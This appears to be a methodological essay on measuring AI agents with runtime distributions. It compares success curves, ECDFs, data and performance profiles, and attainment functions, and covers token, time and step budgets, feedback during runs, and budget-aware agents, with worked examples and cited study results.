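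Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, argue that a model cannot learn anything new by rereading its own work, because the critic is the same model with the same information. They admit that their formal argument limits the information a model can gain, not the quality of its work, and a model can still catch an arithmetic slip by checking. The argument is stronger for facts outside the model, such as how a program behaves when it runs. On 15 hard coding tasks, drawing several independent attempts and using the tests to pick the best levelled off at 13 tasks (86.7%), while revising a program in response to failed tests solved all 15 (100%). The same tests guided the revisions and decided the score, so the 100% applies to a user who already has a complete set of tests.

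An evaluator can be just as badly informed. Li and Shi had a model judge 15 scientific figures from screenshots, and it rated 14 as perfect. A program that measured the layout found only three without defects. An evaluator who relied on the model's ratings would have counted defective figures as successes.

To measure the effect of telling the model whether its answer is right, McFadyen and colleagues ran every task in their main experiment under two conditions. In one, the model was told after each submission, right or wrong, that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Both conditions invited the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. The table shows how many percentage points later submissions added to the first submission's success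 rate.

| Benchmark | Model learns the result | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +25.2 | +9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +16.0 | +12.7 |
| HealthBench | +15.7 | +12.7 |
| TerminalBench | +12.4 | +8.4 |
| FrontierMath | +7.5 | +5.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from about 24% to 50% with feedback and to about 33% without it. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro. On the programming tasks, a model can find many of its mistakes itself by running code, but on an exam question it has no tools and nothing to test its answer against.

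Some of the 25.2 points may come from elimination. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try the next most plausible one. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a question whose answer is a small whole number can be guessed in a similar way. With feedback, models needed about 13 submissions to make 90% of the total gain, compared with three on FrontierMath, where they have to submit working code.

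The feedback was slightly unreliable. In a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, the grading model accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. After those 22 rejections, the model being tested kept searching even though it had already found a correct answer.

More detailed feedback does not always help. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a small model retry failed repairs on SWE-bench Verified. Before each retry, they restored the software to its original state and showed the model its failed repair and the test output. With two attempts, both the original model and one trained in the usual way did worse with this feedback than with two independent attempts. Seeing the failed repair may have led them to repeat the same mistake. Only a model trained specifically on such retries did better with the feedback, solving 41.7% of the tasks at the first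 attempt and 70.7% within eleven.

Simulated restarts assume that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier ones. Retries of this kind also break that assumption, so the runtime of a model that learns from its failures has to be measured on real sequences of attempts.

### Which answer counts?

Any correct submission counted, even one that the model later replaced, so the gain of 9.3 points without feedback does not mean that the models recognised their better answers. Someone asking the same question would have received a list of answers with no indication of which to trust.

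McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct repairs, but this can be true only of the last submission, since later submissions had added 12.7 points to the first. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick the best submission often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. The study gives no figures for these comparisons, although they would show how much of the measured ability is available to a user who cannot check the answers.

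The choice matters for continuous scores too. *Accelerate Bench* scores only the final program. In a close study of 31 runs, Liu and colleagues compared 70 pairs of successive correct versions. The later version was faster in 36 pairs, but it was the fastest so far in only 26. An agent can avoid submitting a slower program by keeping its best version, and in 206 of 480 runs agents restored or selected an earlier version. Xu and colleagues found that some agents in *AutoLab* used their whole budget without leaving a valid final solution. COCO would have credited any target that such a run reached along the way.

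The best, first and last submissions matter to different users. Someone who repairs software and has a good set of tests can stop at the first success, so the runtime is the number of tokens used up to that point. McFadyen and colleagues consider right-or-wrong feedback most realistic in such cases, where running code or checking a formal proof can show whether an answer is correct. A doctor with a medical question has no such check and receives only the model's final answer. For her, the target is a correct final answer, and the runtime includes every token the model uses before it stops, even if it produced the right answer much earlier.

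## What does a cumulative distribution of runtimes show, and what does it hide?

Once an evaluator has set the targets, every run produces either a runtime or a failure. The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) puts them all on one graph. Its height at a budget t is the share of runs that had reached their target by then:

F(t) = (number of runtimes that are at most t) / (number of all runs).

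A failed run has no runtime, so it never adds to the numerator, but it still counts in the denominator. If the denominator excluded failed runs, an agent that solved one task in a hundred would have a curve that reaches 100%.

In an invented example, agents P and Q each attempt five tasks once, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. The table gives their runtimes in millions of tokens.

| Task | P | Q |
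|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | failed |
| 5 | failed | failed |

P's curve starts at zero and rises by 20 percentage points at each runtime. It reaches 20% at 0.1 million tokens, 40% at 0.5 million, 60% at 2 million and 80% at 5 million, then stays at 80% until the limit. Q's curve reaches 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 8 million.

COCO draws its curves from simulated runtimes for many targets at once. With data from a single run, the ECDF is that run's progress graph turned upside down, because it rises one step each time the best value passes another target. *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking* therefore describes cumulative distributions as a generalisation of these single-run graphs.

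### Reading upwards and reading across

Reading up from a budget gives a fixed-budget result. With 2 million tokens per task, P solves 60% of the tasks and Q solves 40%. Reading across from a share of tasks gives a fixed-target result. To solve 60% of the tasks, P needs 2 million tokens per task and Q needs 8 million. Hansen and colleagues describe a runtime found this way as the longest runtime on the easiest 60% of problems. "Easiest" here means the problems that the system being measured solved soonest.

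Runtimes often differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the budget axis is usually logarithmic. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so 2 and 8 million tokens are as far apart as 0.5 and 2 million (log 8 − log 2 = log 4). Up to the point where Q stops solving tasks, its curve is P's curve shifted right by log 4, which means that Q needs four times as many tokens as P to solve the same share of tasks.

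The area to the left of the curve also has a meaning. Suppose the axis starts at a budget t₀, and T₁, …, Tₖ are the k shortest of n runtimes. Below the height k/n, the region to the left of the curve is a stack of k strips, one for each runtime. Each strip is 1/n high and log(Tᵢ/t₀) long, so

area = (1/n) × [log(T₁/t₀) + … + log(Tₖ/t₀)].

Dividing the area by k/n gives the average logarithm of the k runtimes, and undoing the logarithm gives their geometric mean, (T₁ × … × Tₖ)^(1/k). For the three tasks that both agents solved, the geometric mean is 0.46 million tokens for P and 1.86 million for Q, again a factor of four.

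A failed run's strip has no right-hand end. If the evaluator cuts it off at the 10-million-token limit, the failure counts as a success at 10 million tokens. The geometric means over all five tasks are then 1.38 million for P and 3.64 million for Q, and the factor between them shrinks from 4 to 2.6. Measuring the area only up to the limit therefore favours the agent that fails more often.

### Data profiles

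Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a version of this curve called the data profile. If solver s needs t(p, s) evaluations to reach the target on problem p, which has n(p) variables, the profile is

d(α) = share of problems for which t(p, s) / (n(p) + 1) ≤ α.

Problems with more variables usually need more evaluations, and the division adjusts for this. A data profile uses one target per problem and pools problems of different dimensions, whereas COCO uses many targets per problem and draws a separate curve for each dimension.

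On 53 smooth problems, Moré and Wild compared the surface-fitting method NEWUOA with NMSMAX and APPSPACK, which move a pattern of points towards better values. With a budget of 10 units, where a unit is n + 1 evaluations, NEWUOA solved almost 35% of the problems and the other two solved about 10% each. NEWUOA needed 20 units to solve half of the problems, while NMSMAX needed 35 and APPSPACK needed 55.

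Moré and Wild note that a solver's data profile does not depend on which other solvers are in the comparison. This is true once the targets are fixed, but their own targets depend on the other solvers because they are based on the best value that any compared solver found, as are the default targets in quality profiles. BBOB's targets and a pass mark set by a program's tests don't depend on the solvers being compared.

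Porcelli and Toint (2017), in *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms*, use the area under a data profile as a single score for tuning an optimiser's settings. The score depends on the range of budgets it covers. When they shortened the range from 2,000 units to 300, the tuned optimiser did better at small budgets. When they counted only budgets from 1,500 to 2,000 units, the tuned optimiser should have solved more problems in the end, but it did not because the tuning search settled on a poor solution.

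### Performance profiles

A performance profile looks much like an ECDF of runtimes, but its horizontal axis shows a ratio. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, divide each runtime by the shortest runtime of any solver on the same problem:

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (shortest t on problem p),

ρ(τ) = share of problems for which r(p, s) ≤ τ.

The curve's height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. Failures count as infinitely large ratios, so for large τ the curve levels off at the share of problems the solver solved.

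Dolan and Moré wanted to avoid two faults of average runtimes. A few problems with very long runtimes can dominate the average, and leaving out every problem that any solver failed puts the most dependable solvers at a disadvantage. In their test on control and parameter-estimation problems, the solver LOQO was fastest on 61% of the problems. SNOPT was fastest less often but solved over 90% of them, and had the highest curve at runtime ratios above 40.

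The drawback is that each ratio depends on who else took part. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, demonstrate this with invented runtimes for three solvers:

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

With all three solvers included, C is within twice the best time on three problems and B on only two, so C looks better than B. Without A, B is within twice the best time on all five problems, and C is still at three. On problem 4, for example, B's ratio to the best time falls from 5 to 1 because the best time is now B's own instead of A's. The runtimes haven't changed, so the ECDFs of B and C would be the same with or without A.

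Gould and Scott found the same effect in real data from 207 least-squares problems. When they compared the solvers ma97, mi35 and diag, mi35 had the lowest curve for ratios up to 5. When they removed ma97, mi35's curve was above diag's for ratios up to 10. They suggest drawing a series of profiles and removing the leading solver each time. Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet (2017), in *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, advise readers to compare each solver only with the best one.

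Moré and Wild overlook this limit in one of their examples. At τ = 2, one solver's curve is at about 55% and another's is at about 35%. They conclude that the lower solver needs more than twice as many evaluations as the higher one on roughly 20% of the problems. This does not follow. If a third solver needs 100 evaluations, the higher solver 190 and the lower one 210, only the higher solver is within a factor of two of the best, although the lower one needs just 11% more evaluations than the higher one.

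A performance profile can also hide the runtimes completely. In an example adapted from Moré and Wild, one model solves 40 of 100 tasks using 1 million tokens each, and a second model solves the other 60 using 5 million each. The models solve no tasks in common, so each has a ratio of 1 on every task it solves. Their profiles are flat lines at 40% and 60%, with the second model ahead everywhere. The ECDFs show that the second model solves nothing with less than 5 million tokens, which matters to a user limited to 3 million.

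The performance profile's dependence on competitors is a serious drawback for comparing AI models, because a new release could rearrange the curves of all the older models. With only two models, however, the performance profile compares runtimes on the same task, which the ECDF does not. Performance profiles and data profiles both remain in use, and the benchmarking platform OptiProfiler (Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang, 2026) draws both.

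### The attainment function

COCO's curve averages over a list of targets, and the average conceals how the successes are spread. A height of 50% could mean that half of the runs reached every target, or that every run reached the easier half of the targets. López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, recommend keeping the two dimensions apart. For every budget t and every value z, the empirical attainment function gives

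a(t, z) = share of runs whose best value after t evaluations is at most z.

The function a(t, z) does not require preset targets. If half of the runs reached every value, a(t, z) is 50% for every z. If every run reached only the easier half of the values, a(t, z) is 100% for those values and 0% for the rest.

The ECDF for a set of m targets is the average of the attainment function over those targets:

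F(t) = (1/m) × [a(t, z₁) + … + a(t, zₘ)].

Both sides count the same pairs of runs and targets, the left side run by run and the right side target by target. As the number of evenly spread targets grows, the sum approaches an integral over z, which gives a version of the ECDF without a list of targets. That version still requires a highest value, a lowest value and a scale. For BBOB, López-Ibáñez and colleagues adopt COCO's range and logarithmic scale, so they remove only part of the designer's choice.

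The choice of targets affects how algorithms rank. When 211 algorithms were ranked by the area under each kind of curve, the reported differences work out to an average shift of about 0.6 places in ten dimensions and one place in two dimensions with COCO's 51 targets. With only five targets, the shifts are about 1.5 and 2.8 places, respectively. COCO's list is therefore fine enough for most purposes, but an AI evaluation with four or five score thresholds could easily reverse the order of models with similar results.

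### AI success curves are ECDFs

McFadyen and colleagues define their success curves without reference to runtime distributions. For run i, let sᵢ be the final credited score and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the run first attained it. Writing 1(…) for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, they define

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t), and S(t) = (1/N) × [S₁(t) + … + S_N(t)],

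where N is the number of runs.

On a pass/fail task, sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Give each successful run the runtime Tᵢ = κᵢ and each failed run the runtime Tᵢ = ∞. Then sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1(Tᵢ ≤ t) at every finite t: both are 1 for a successful run from κᵢ onwards, and both are 0 in all other cases. Substituting this into the average gives

The cumulative distribution of runtimes, F(t), gives the fraction of the N runtimes T₁, …, T_N that are at most t. This equals S(t), the success rate at budget t, because a run succeeds within that budget exactly when its runtime is at most t. Writing 1(Tᵢ ≤ t) for 1 if run i succeeds within the budget and 0 otherwise, we have S(t) = (1/N) × [1(T₁ ≤ t) + … + 1(T_N ≤ t)] = (number of runtimes that are at most t) / N = F(t).

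The success curve is an ECDF of runtimes, with the failures in the denominator.

The identity does not hold for HealthBench, where scores lie between 0 and 1, because the formula gives a run no credit until it reaches its best score. A run that scores 0.5 after 5,000 tokens and 0.6 after 15,000 counts as zero at 10,000 tokens. If the formula credited the best score so far, the run would count as 0.5. The average over runs would then equal the attainment function averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because a run whose best score so far is 0.5 has reached half of them. The HealthBench curves hardly rose after 16,000 tokens, so the choice of formula matters mainly at smaller budgets.

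### Where the curve ends

A COCO run can add up to 51 steps to the curve, one for each target, while a run on a pass/fail task adds at most one. Success curves also lack simulated restarts, so they end at the token limit, where their height is the success rate. COCO's curve continues past the longest run and ends at the share of function–target pairs that at least one run solved. A cross on COCO's curve marks the median length of the unsuccessful runs.

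Without restarts, the curve can look the same for a model that solves a few tasks reliably and one that solves many tasks occasionally. Suppose one model always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Every attempt takes 1 million tokens, whether or not it succeeds. Both curves jump to 50% at 1 million tokens. If failed attempts can be repeated independently, the second model reaches an expected 75% at 2 million tokens and 87.5% at 3 million, while the first stays at 50%.

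McFadyen and colleagues tested something close to a restart policy. They compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The table shows the average results at each benchmark's full budget, and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs overtake at (tokens) |
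|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the first two benchmarks, the point where a single-run curve levels off is weak evidence of what the model could achieve with more attempts and a way of recognising a good answer. On the other three, splitting the budget helps only when the budget is near the limit, because a tenth of a smaller budget isn't enough for the work. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

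### One curve, different tasks

An ECDF does not record which task each runtime came from. If one model solves only the odd-numbered tasks of a benchmark and another only the even-numbered ones, and their runtimes are the same, their curves are identical. Replacing one model with the other would leave the curve unchanged, even though the new model would fail every task the old one solved. The curves also don't show that the two models together could solve the whole benchmark, because two copies of one model, which together solve only half of it, would produce the same curves.

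The horizontal gap between two curves has the same weakness. Suppose a third agent, R, has P's five results in reverse order. R's curve is identical to P's, so R also appears to be four times faster than Q. The individual runtimes, in millions of tokens, show something different:

| Task | Q | R | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | failed | Q |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Q, by a factor of 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | R, by a factor of 4 |
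| 4 | failed | 0.5 | R |
| 5 | failed | 0.1 | R |

"Four times faster" is true of one task in five. At a height of 40%, the gap between the curves is the difference between Q's runtime on task 2 and R's on task 4. The gap between P and Q did hold for each task that both had solved, but only because the same tasks were hard for both, which the curves don't show. Moré and Wild's figures of 20 and 55 units for half of the problems have the same limitation, since NEWUOA and APPSPACK may have solved different halves.

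AISI found that newer AI models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, which a cumulative distribution of runtimes can hide. An evaluator can check for this by plotting each task's runtime for one model against its runtime for the other, with failures along the edges. Each task that both models solved gives a ratio of their runtimes, and the points along the edges show how many tasks only one model solved.

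### When curves cross

A system whose curve is always above another's solves more of the benchmark at any budget. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the budget. López-Ibáñez and colleagues found that on one ten-variable BBOB function, BFGS, a classical method that uses estimates of the function's slope, outperformed CMA-ES between about 50 and 3,000 evaluations. After that, CMA-ES was ahead and reached the final precision more reliably.

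Ranking models by a single summary number weights some budgets more than others. Suppose model A solves a task in 1 million tokens nine times out of ten and in 100 million the tenth time, while model B always needs 5 million. B is faster on average, at 5 million tokens to A's 10.9 million. Yet with a budget of 3 million tokens, A succeeds 90% of the time and B never does. For the same reason, Hansen and colleagues warn that a real entrant's curve can cross that of COCO's composite of the best 2009 entrants, whose data they select by average runtime.

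### The mix of tasks sets the shape

The same model can produce differently shaped curves on different suites. For example, a model might need a fixed number of tokens for each task, with no luck involved. If a suite's tasks need between 0.1 and 100 million tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the model's curve is a straight line on that scale and rises about ten percentage points with each doubling of the budget. If half of the tasks need 0.1 million tokens and the other half need 30 million, the curve jumps to 50% at 0.1 million and stays flat until 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens might conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

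COCO's designers produce the straight line on purpose. When they set 31 targets using reference budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 0.5 to 50 evaluations per variable, the reference algorithm's curve is roughly a diagonal line between those two budgets. AISI's finding that success on its cyber tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget may likewise be partly due to how widely its tasks are spread in difficulty. The finding does not show that the chance of solving any particular task grows that way.

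The mix of problems can also change which system is ahead. Moré and Wild made noisy versions of their 53 smooth problems by adding small oscillations, and versions with kinks by replacing squares with absolute values. Within 100 units, the best solver solved about 90% of the smooth problems, almost 70% of the noisy ones and no more than 40% of those with kinks. NMSMAX solved more of the smooth and noisy problems than APPSPACK, but APPSPACK solved more of those with kinks at every budget. A suite that combined the three sets could put either solver ahead, depending on the proportions.

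In a small suite, a single task can noticeably change the curve's shape. Dolan and Moré prove that changing the results on one of n problems moves a performance profile by at most 1/n, and the same bound holds for an ECDF that gives every task equal weight. For the 12 FrontierMath tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, the bound is 8.3 percentage points. Repeating each task five times makes the curve smoother but does not add tasks, so its uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole tasks, not by treating the 60 runs as independent.

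Hansen and colleagues limit how much aggregation hides by drawing separate curves for groups of functions with similar properties, and they never combine results from problems with different numbers of variables. Users know how many variables their problem has before they choose an algorithm, so a combined curve would hide information they could have used to choose. Evaluators of AI agents can likewise separate tasks by subject, but they have no equally simple measure of a task's size.

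## What is a budget for an AI agent, and does the agent adapt to it?

COCO counts function evaluations because the count does not depend on the computer or the code. Tušar and colleagues add that in real applications an evaluation is often a simulation that takes far longer than the algorithm's own calculations, so the number of evaluations is a good guide to the total running time. No single operation accounts for most of an AI agent's resource use. One step may list the files in a folder, and the next may start a program that runs for an hour. The evaluator has to choose whether to measure the budget in steps, tokens, clock time or money, and the choice can change which agent appears to use fewer resources.

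### How tokens add up

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the record of the run at every step. Suppose the record starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each step. Over n steps, the model reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1) tokens.

An agent reads 10.1 million tokens over a 100-step run, although the run's record is only 200,000 tokens long at the end. Over a 200-step run it reads 40.2 million, about four times as many.

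Nearly all of this is text the model has read before, and providers charge less for it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) gives the usual order of prices. Output tokens cost the most because the model generates them one at a time. Fresh input costs less, and cached input, which the provider has already processed and stored, costs the least. Reasoning tokens, which a model writes before its visible answer, count as output even when the provider hides them.

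*Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's record, expresses the cost of input in units of one fresh token:

cost = fresh tokens + 0.1 × cached tokens + tokens read by the summariser.

In the 100-step example, 200,000 tokens are fresh and 9.9 million are cached, so the input costs as much as 1.19 million fresh tokens.

Shortening the record can raise the bill even as it lowers the token count, because the cache only works while the beginning of the record stays the same. If the scaffold deletes a 10,000-token message from the start of a 100,000-token record, the provider has to process the other 90,000 tokens again, so the next call costs 90,000 units instead of 10,000. Each later call saves only 1,000 units, so the deletion takes 80 more calls to pay for itself. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that providers also bill text written into the cache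 at a separate multiple of the input price.

Some researchers avoid the build-up of input tokens by counting only output tokens. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) does this, and leaves out dollar costs because they depend on each provider's prices. But the type of token counted affects how failed and successful attempts compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests agents on software faults that need changes in several places. In its tests, OpenAI's Codex used 32.5% more input tokens on failed repairs than on successful ones, and 156% more output tokens.

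### What each unit favours

| Unit | What a shared limit holds equal | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Calls to the main model | Agents that reason at length or issue several commands per call |
| All tokens | Text read and written, whatever its price | Short records, and large models, whose tokens count the same as a small model's |
| Output tokens | Text written | Agents that read a lot and write little |
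| Clock time | Waiting time | Fast services, and several agents working at once |
| Money | The bill at current prices | Cheap models and heavy use of the cache |

A step limit is easy to apply. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) allowed agents 15, 30 or 50 messages for tasks such as forecasting which of four papers would attract the most citations. Of the 1,759 runs they examined, 504 ended at the limit. An AI judge found that in more than half of these the agent had been repeating itself without making progress, so many of them might have failed even with more messages.

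### Converting turns and hours into tokens

McFadyen and colleagues compared published limits by looking up how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have applied. They averaged these figures within each model, then took the median across models.

For SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns corresponded to 34 times as many tokens as 50 turns. The first 50 turns used roughly 9,500 tokens each and the next 200 roughly 78,000 each, as one would expect when a model rereads a growing record. For TerminalBench, the longest time limit is about 20 times the shortest, but its token equivalent is less than eight times as large, possibly because many runs finished early or spent time waiting for programs.

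These conversions hold only for the models, scaffold and service speeds they are based on. If a provider doubled its speed, a ten-minute limit would correspond to more tokens.

The token budgets in the study cover everything the tested model reads and writes, but not the tokens used by the grading model, GPT-4o-mini. This is reasonable when only the evaluator uses the grades. In the runs with feedback, however, the tested model also used them to decide whether to continue, and it could receive hundreds of grades without using any of its budget. COCO, by contrast, counts each time an optimiser learns the value of a candidate. A user who has to pay someone to check each answer would need to add that expense to the budget.

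### Two units, two rankings

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured both time and tokens. The researchers asked agents to write programs that solve planning problems, such as where to open depots, by a prescribed method. Each agent had up to ten attempts at each of 81 problems. The researchers averaged the time and tokens each agent used through its first success, or through its last attempt if none succeeded.

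Across eleven models, the rank correlation between mean time and mean tokens was only 0.47, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. The table shows six of these models, using attempts that started afresh after each failure.

| Model | Agent time (seconds) | Tokens (thousands) | Rank by time | Rank by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
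| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.5 | 60.9 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.7 | 199.5 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 277.6 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3 | 85.7 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 114.8 | 92.2 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 121.4 | 105.1 | 11 | 7 |

The two Luna models account for much of the disagreement. Without them, the correlation in the same figures is 0.70. The Luna models used more than 3,300 tokens per second of agent time, while Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used fewer than 1,000. All four ran in the same tool, so differences in bookkeeping can't explain the gap.

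Token counts are hard to compare when the models come from different companies. Each company splits text into tokens in its own way, so the same text can give different counts. A twelfth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was left out of the token comparison because its tool does not show how cached tokens relate to the rest of the input. Clock time avoids these problems but depends on the speed of the provider's service.

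Whether a technique looks worthwhile can also depend on the unit. In a second set of attempts, the model diagnosed each failure before trying again. For Claude Sonnet 5, this cut the mean time from 121.4 to 107.9 seconds and raised the mean number of tokens from 105,100 to 133,300.

A limit on an agent's steps can also miss some of the system's language model calls. Some scaffolds for web agents include modules that save lessons from earlier tasks, and these modules make calls of their own. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) counted those calls when they compared three modules with a plain agent on 655 tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Agents with a module had 10 steps per task, and the plain agent had 15, to bring their total token use closer. The table gives the average success rate over three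 runs, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.8% (73.6) | 32.7% (90.2) | 42.1% (95.5) |
| With stored workflows (AWM) | 39.3% (99.3) | 27.0% (88.5) | 38.0% (115.0) |
| With stored program functions (ASI) | 41.0% (107.3) | 29.0% (99.8) | 40.2% (125.8) |
| With stored strategies (ReasoningBank) | 39.3% (82.6) | 24.6% (81.0) | 37.0% (101.9) |

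The plain agent had the highest success rate with every model, and with two of the three it also used the fewest tokens. But it also received page text with duplicates removed, which may explain some of its advantage. On a second benchmark, of office software tasks, it tied with the best module.

### Would a short run have gone the same way?

Once the unit is chosen, an evaluator can make one long run and read the results for all smaller budgets off its curve, provided that the run would have gone the same way up to each point under a smaller limit. Tušar and colleagues name several kinds of optimiser that break this assumption. Some build an approximation of the function that is quick to compute and save a few real evaluations for the end. Others reserve evaluations for a final local search or, like L-SHADE, adjust their settings to the total budget.

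They demonstrated the problem with a version of differential evolution that keeps more candidates when its budget is larger. With ten variables, it keeps 12 candidates for a budget of 100 evaluations, 27 for 1,000 and 48 for 10,000. They ran it with five budgets on all 24 BBOB functions. With ten variables, the versions with smaller budgets generally improved faster at the start, although the two smallest budgets performed very similarly early on. Someone who stopped the 10,000-evaluation version after 100 evaluations would therefore underrate how well the method does when its budget is set to 100.

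Their remedy is to make separate runs at several budgets and join the results into one curve. Applied to an agent with limits of 1, 3, 10 and 30 million tokens, it works like this:

1. Up to 1 million tokens, the curve follows the run with a limit of 1 million.
2. Between 1 and 3 million, it follows the run with a limit of 3 million. The evaluator has to pay for that run's first million tokens but ignores what it achieved in them.
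3. The runs with limits of 10 and 30 million supply the remaining stretches in the same way.

The curve can jump where it switches from one run to the next. Between the chosen limits, it is still an approximation, because its value at 2 million comes from a run whose limit was 3 million.

The four runs use at most 1 + 3 + 10 + 30 = 44 million tokens, 47% more than the 30 million for the longest run alone. If each limit is r times the one before, the total stays below r/(r − 1) times the largest limit, so doubling the limit each time keeps the total below twice the largest limit. A finer grid requires more evaluations. Tušar and colleagues calculate that testing ten budgets in every tenfold range, up to 1,000 evaluations, would need 4,859 evaluations in total. Testing every budget from 1 to 1,000 would need 500,500.

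The joined curve keeps the best result so far, including results from earlier runs, which does not suit pass/fail tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whatever its limit. With four runs, the joined curve would rise from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and about 94%, because it would count successes from all four attempts but the budget of only one. Plotting the success rate at each limit separately avoids this. Such a plot can also fall, which would reveal any harm from a larger limit.

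### Which agents depend on their budget?

One long run is enough if neither the model nor the scaffold uses the limit, but some agents are designed to use it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduces Budget Tracker, which first advises the agent how to use its tools when it has much or little of its budget left. After every round, it shows how much of each tool's budget the agent has used and has left. This is meant to make the agent change its strategy, so a long run is weak evidence of how it would behave with a small budget. Even a limit that appears only once in the instructions could have some effect. Benchek and colleagues suspected this when three models scored slightly higher with a visible limit than with none.

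An evaluator can check for such an effect by running a batch with a small limit and comparing its success rate with the rate the long runs had reached by the same number of tokens. With 500 runs in each group and success rates near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points. A smaller batch would detect only large effects.

An agent can summarise its record without adapting to its budget. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold summarised the record when it reached a fixed length, whatever the total budget, so it treated a short run the same as the start of a long one. A scaffold that summarised earlier when the total budget was small would make the agent's behaviour depend on its budget.

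McFadyen and colleagues set all the models to high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so the left-hand end of their curves shows high-effort agents that had to stop early. A user with a small budget could choose low effort instead. On the practical tasks in *Claw-Eval*, GPT-5.4 scored nearly the same at low effort with less than half the output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also do not report whether the models knew their token limits.

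### Cut-off curves and cost frontiers

A cost frontier shows the best result anyone could get from a model at each budget. A curve made by cutting off long runs is not a frontier, because nobody tried to get the best result at the smaller budgets. For example, an agent might use 2 million tokens to read a program and test ideas before it changes anything. It would score zero at 1 million tokens on the cut-off curve. If it had known that it had only 1 million, it might have attempted a quick repair and sometimes succeeded.

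Cut-off curves can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks in runs with a budget of 10 million tokens. Those runs had solved 30% by 1 million tokens, but runs planned for 1 million solve 40%. The cut-off curve shows a gain of 20 points from the larger budget, but the gain over the runs planned for 1 million is only 10.

Planned runs may also fall short of the frontier, because they show only the best result among the settings the evaluator tried, and another scaffold or effort level might do better. An agent that knows the limit could rush and do worse than if it had ignored it. A cut-off curve can fairly be read as a lower bound on how well the model can do for a given amount of money.

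### Can agents judge what they will need?

An agent can adapt to a limit only if it has some idea of how much work remains. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can estimate this in *BAGEN*, using five models in four settings, including a box-pushing puzzle, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They first let each agent work without a budget limit and recorded the resources it used. Then they showed the same model the record up to each turn and asked it to estimate a range for the resources still needed or declare the task impossible. Asking during the original run would have added the resources used for the estimates to those used for the task.

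In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In successful software repairs, the actual remaining cost fell inside the predicted range 6.5% of the time for Qwen3-235B, the lowest rate, and 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant, the highest. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether a task was still feasible (r ≈ 0.35).

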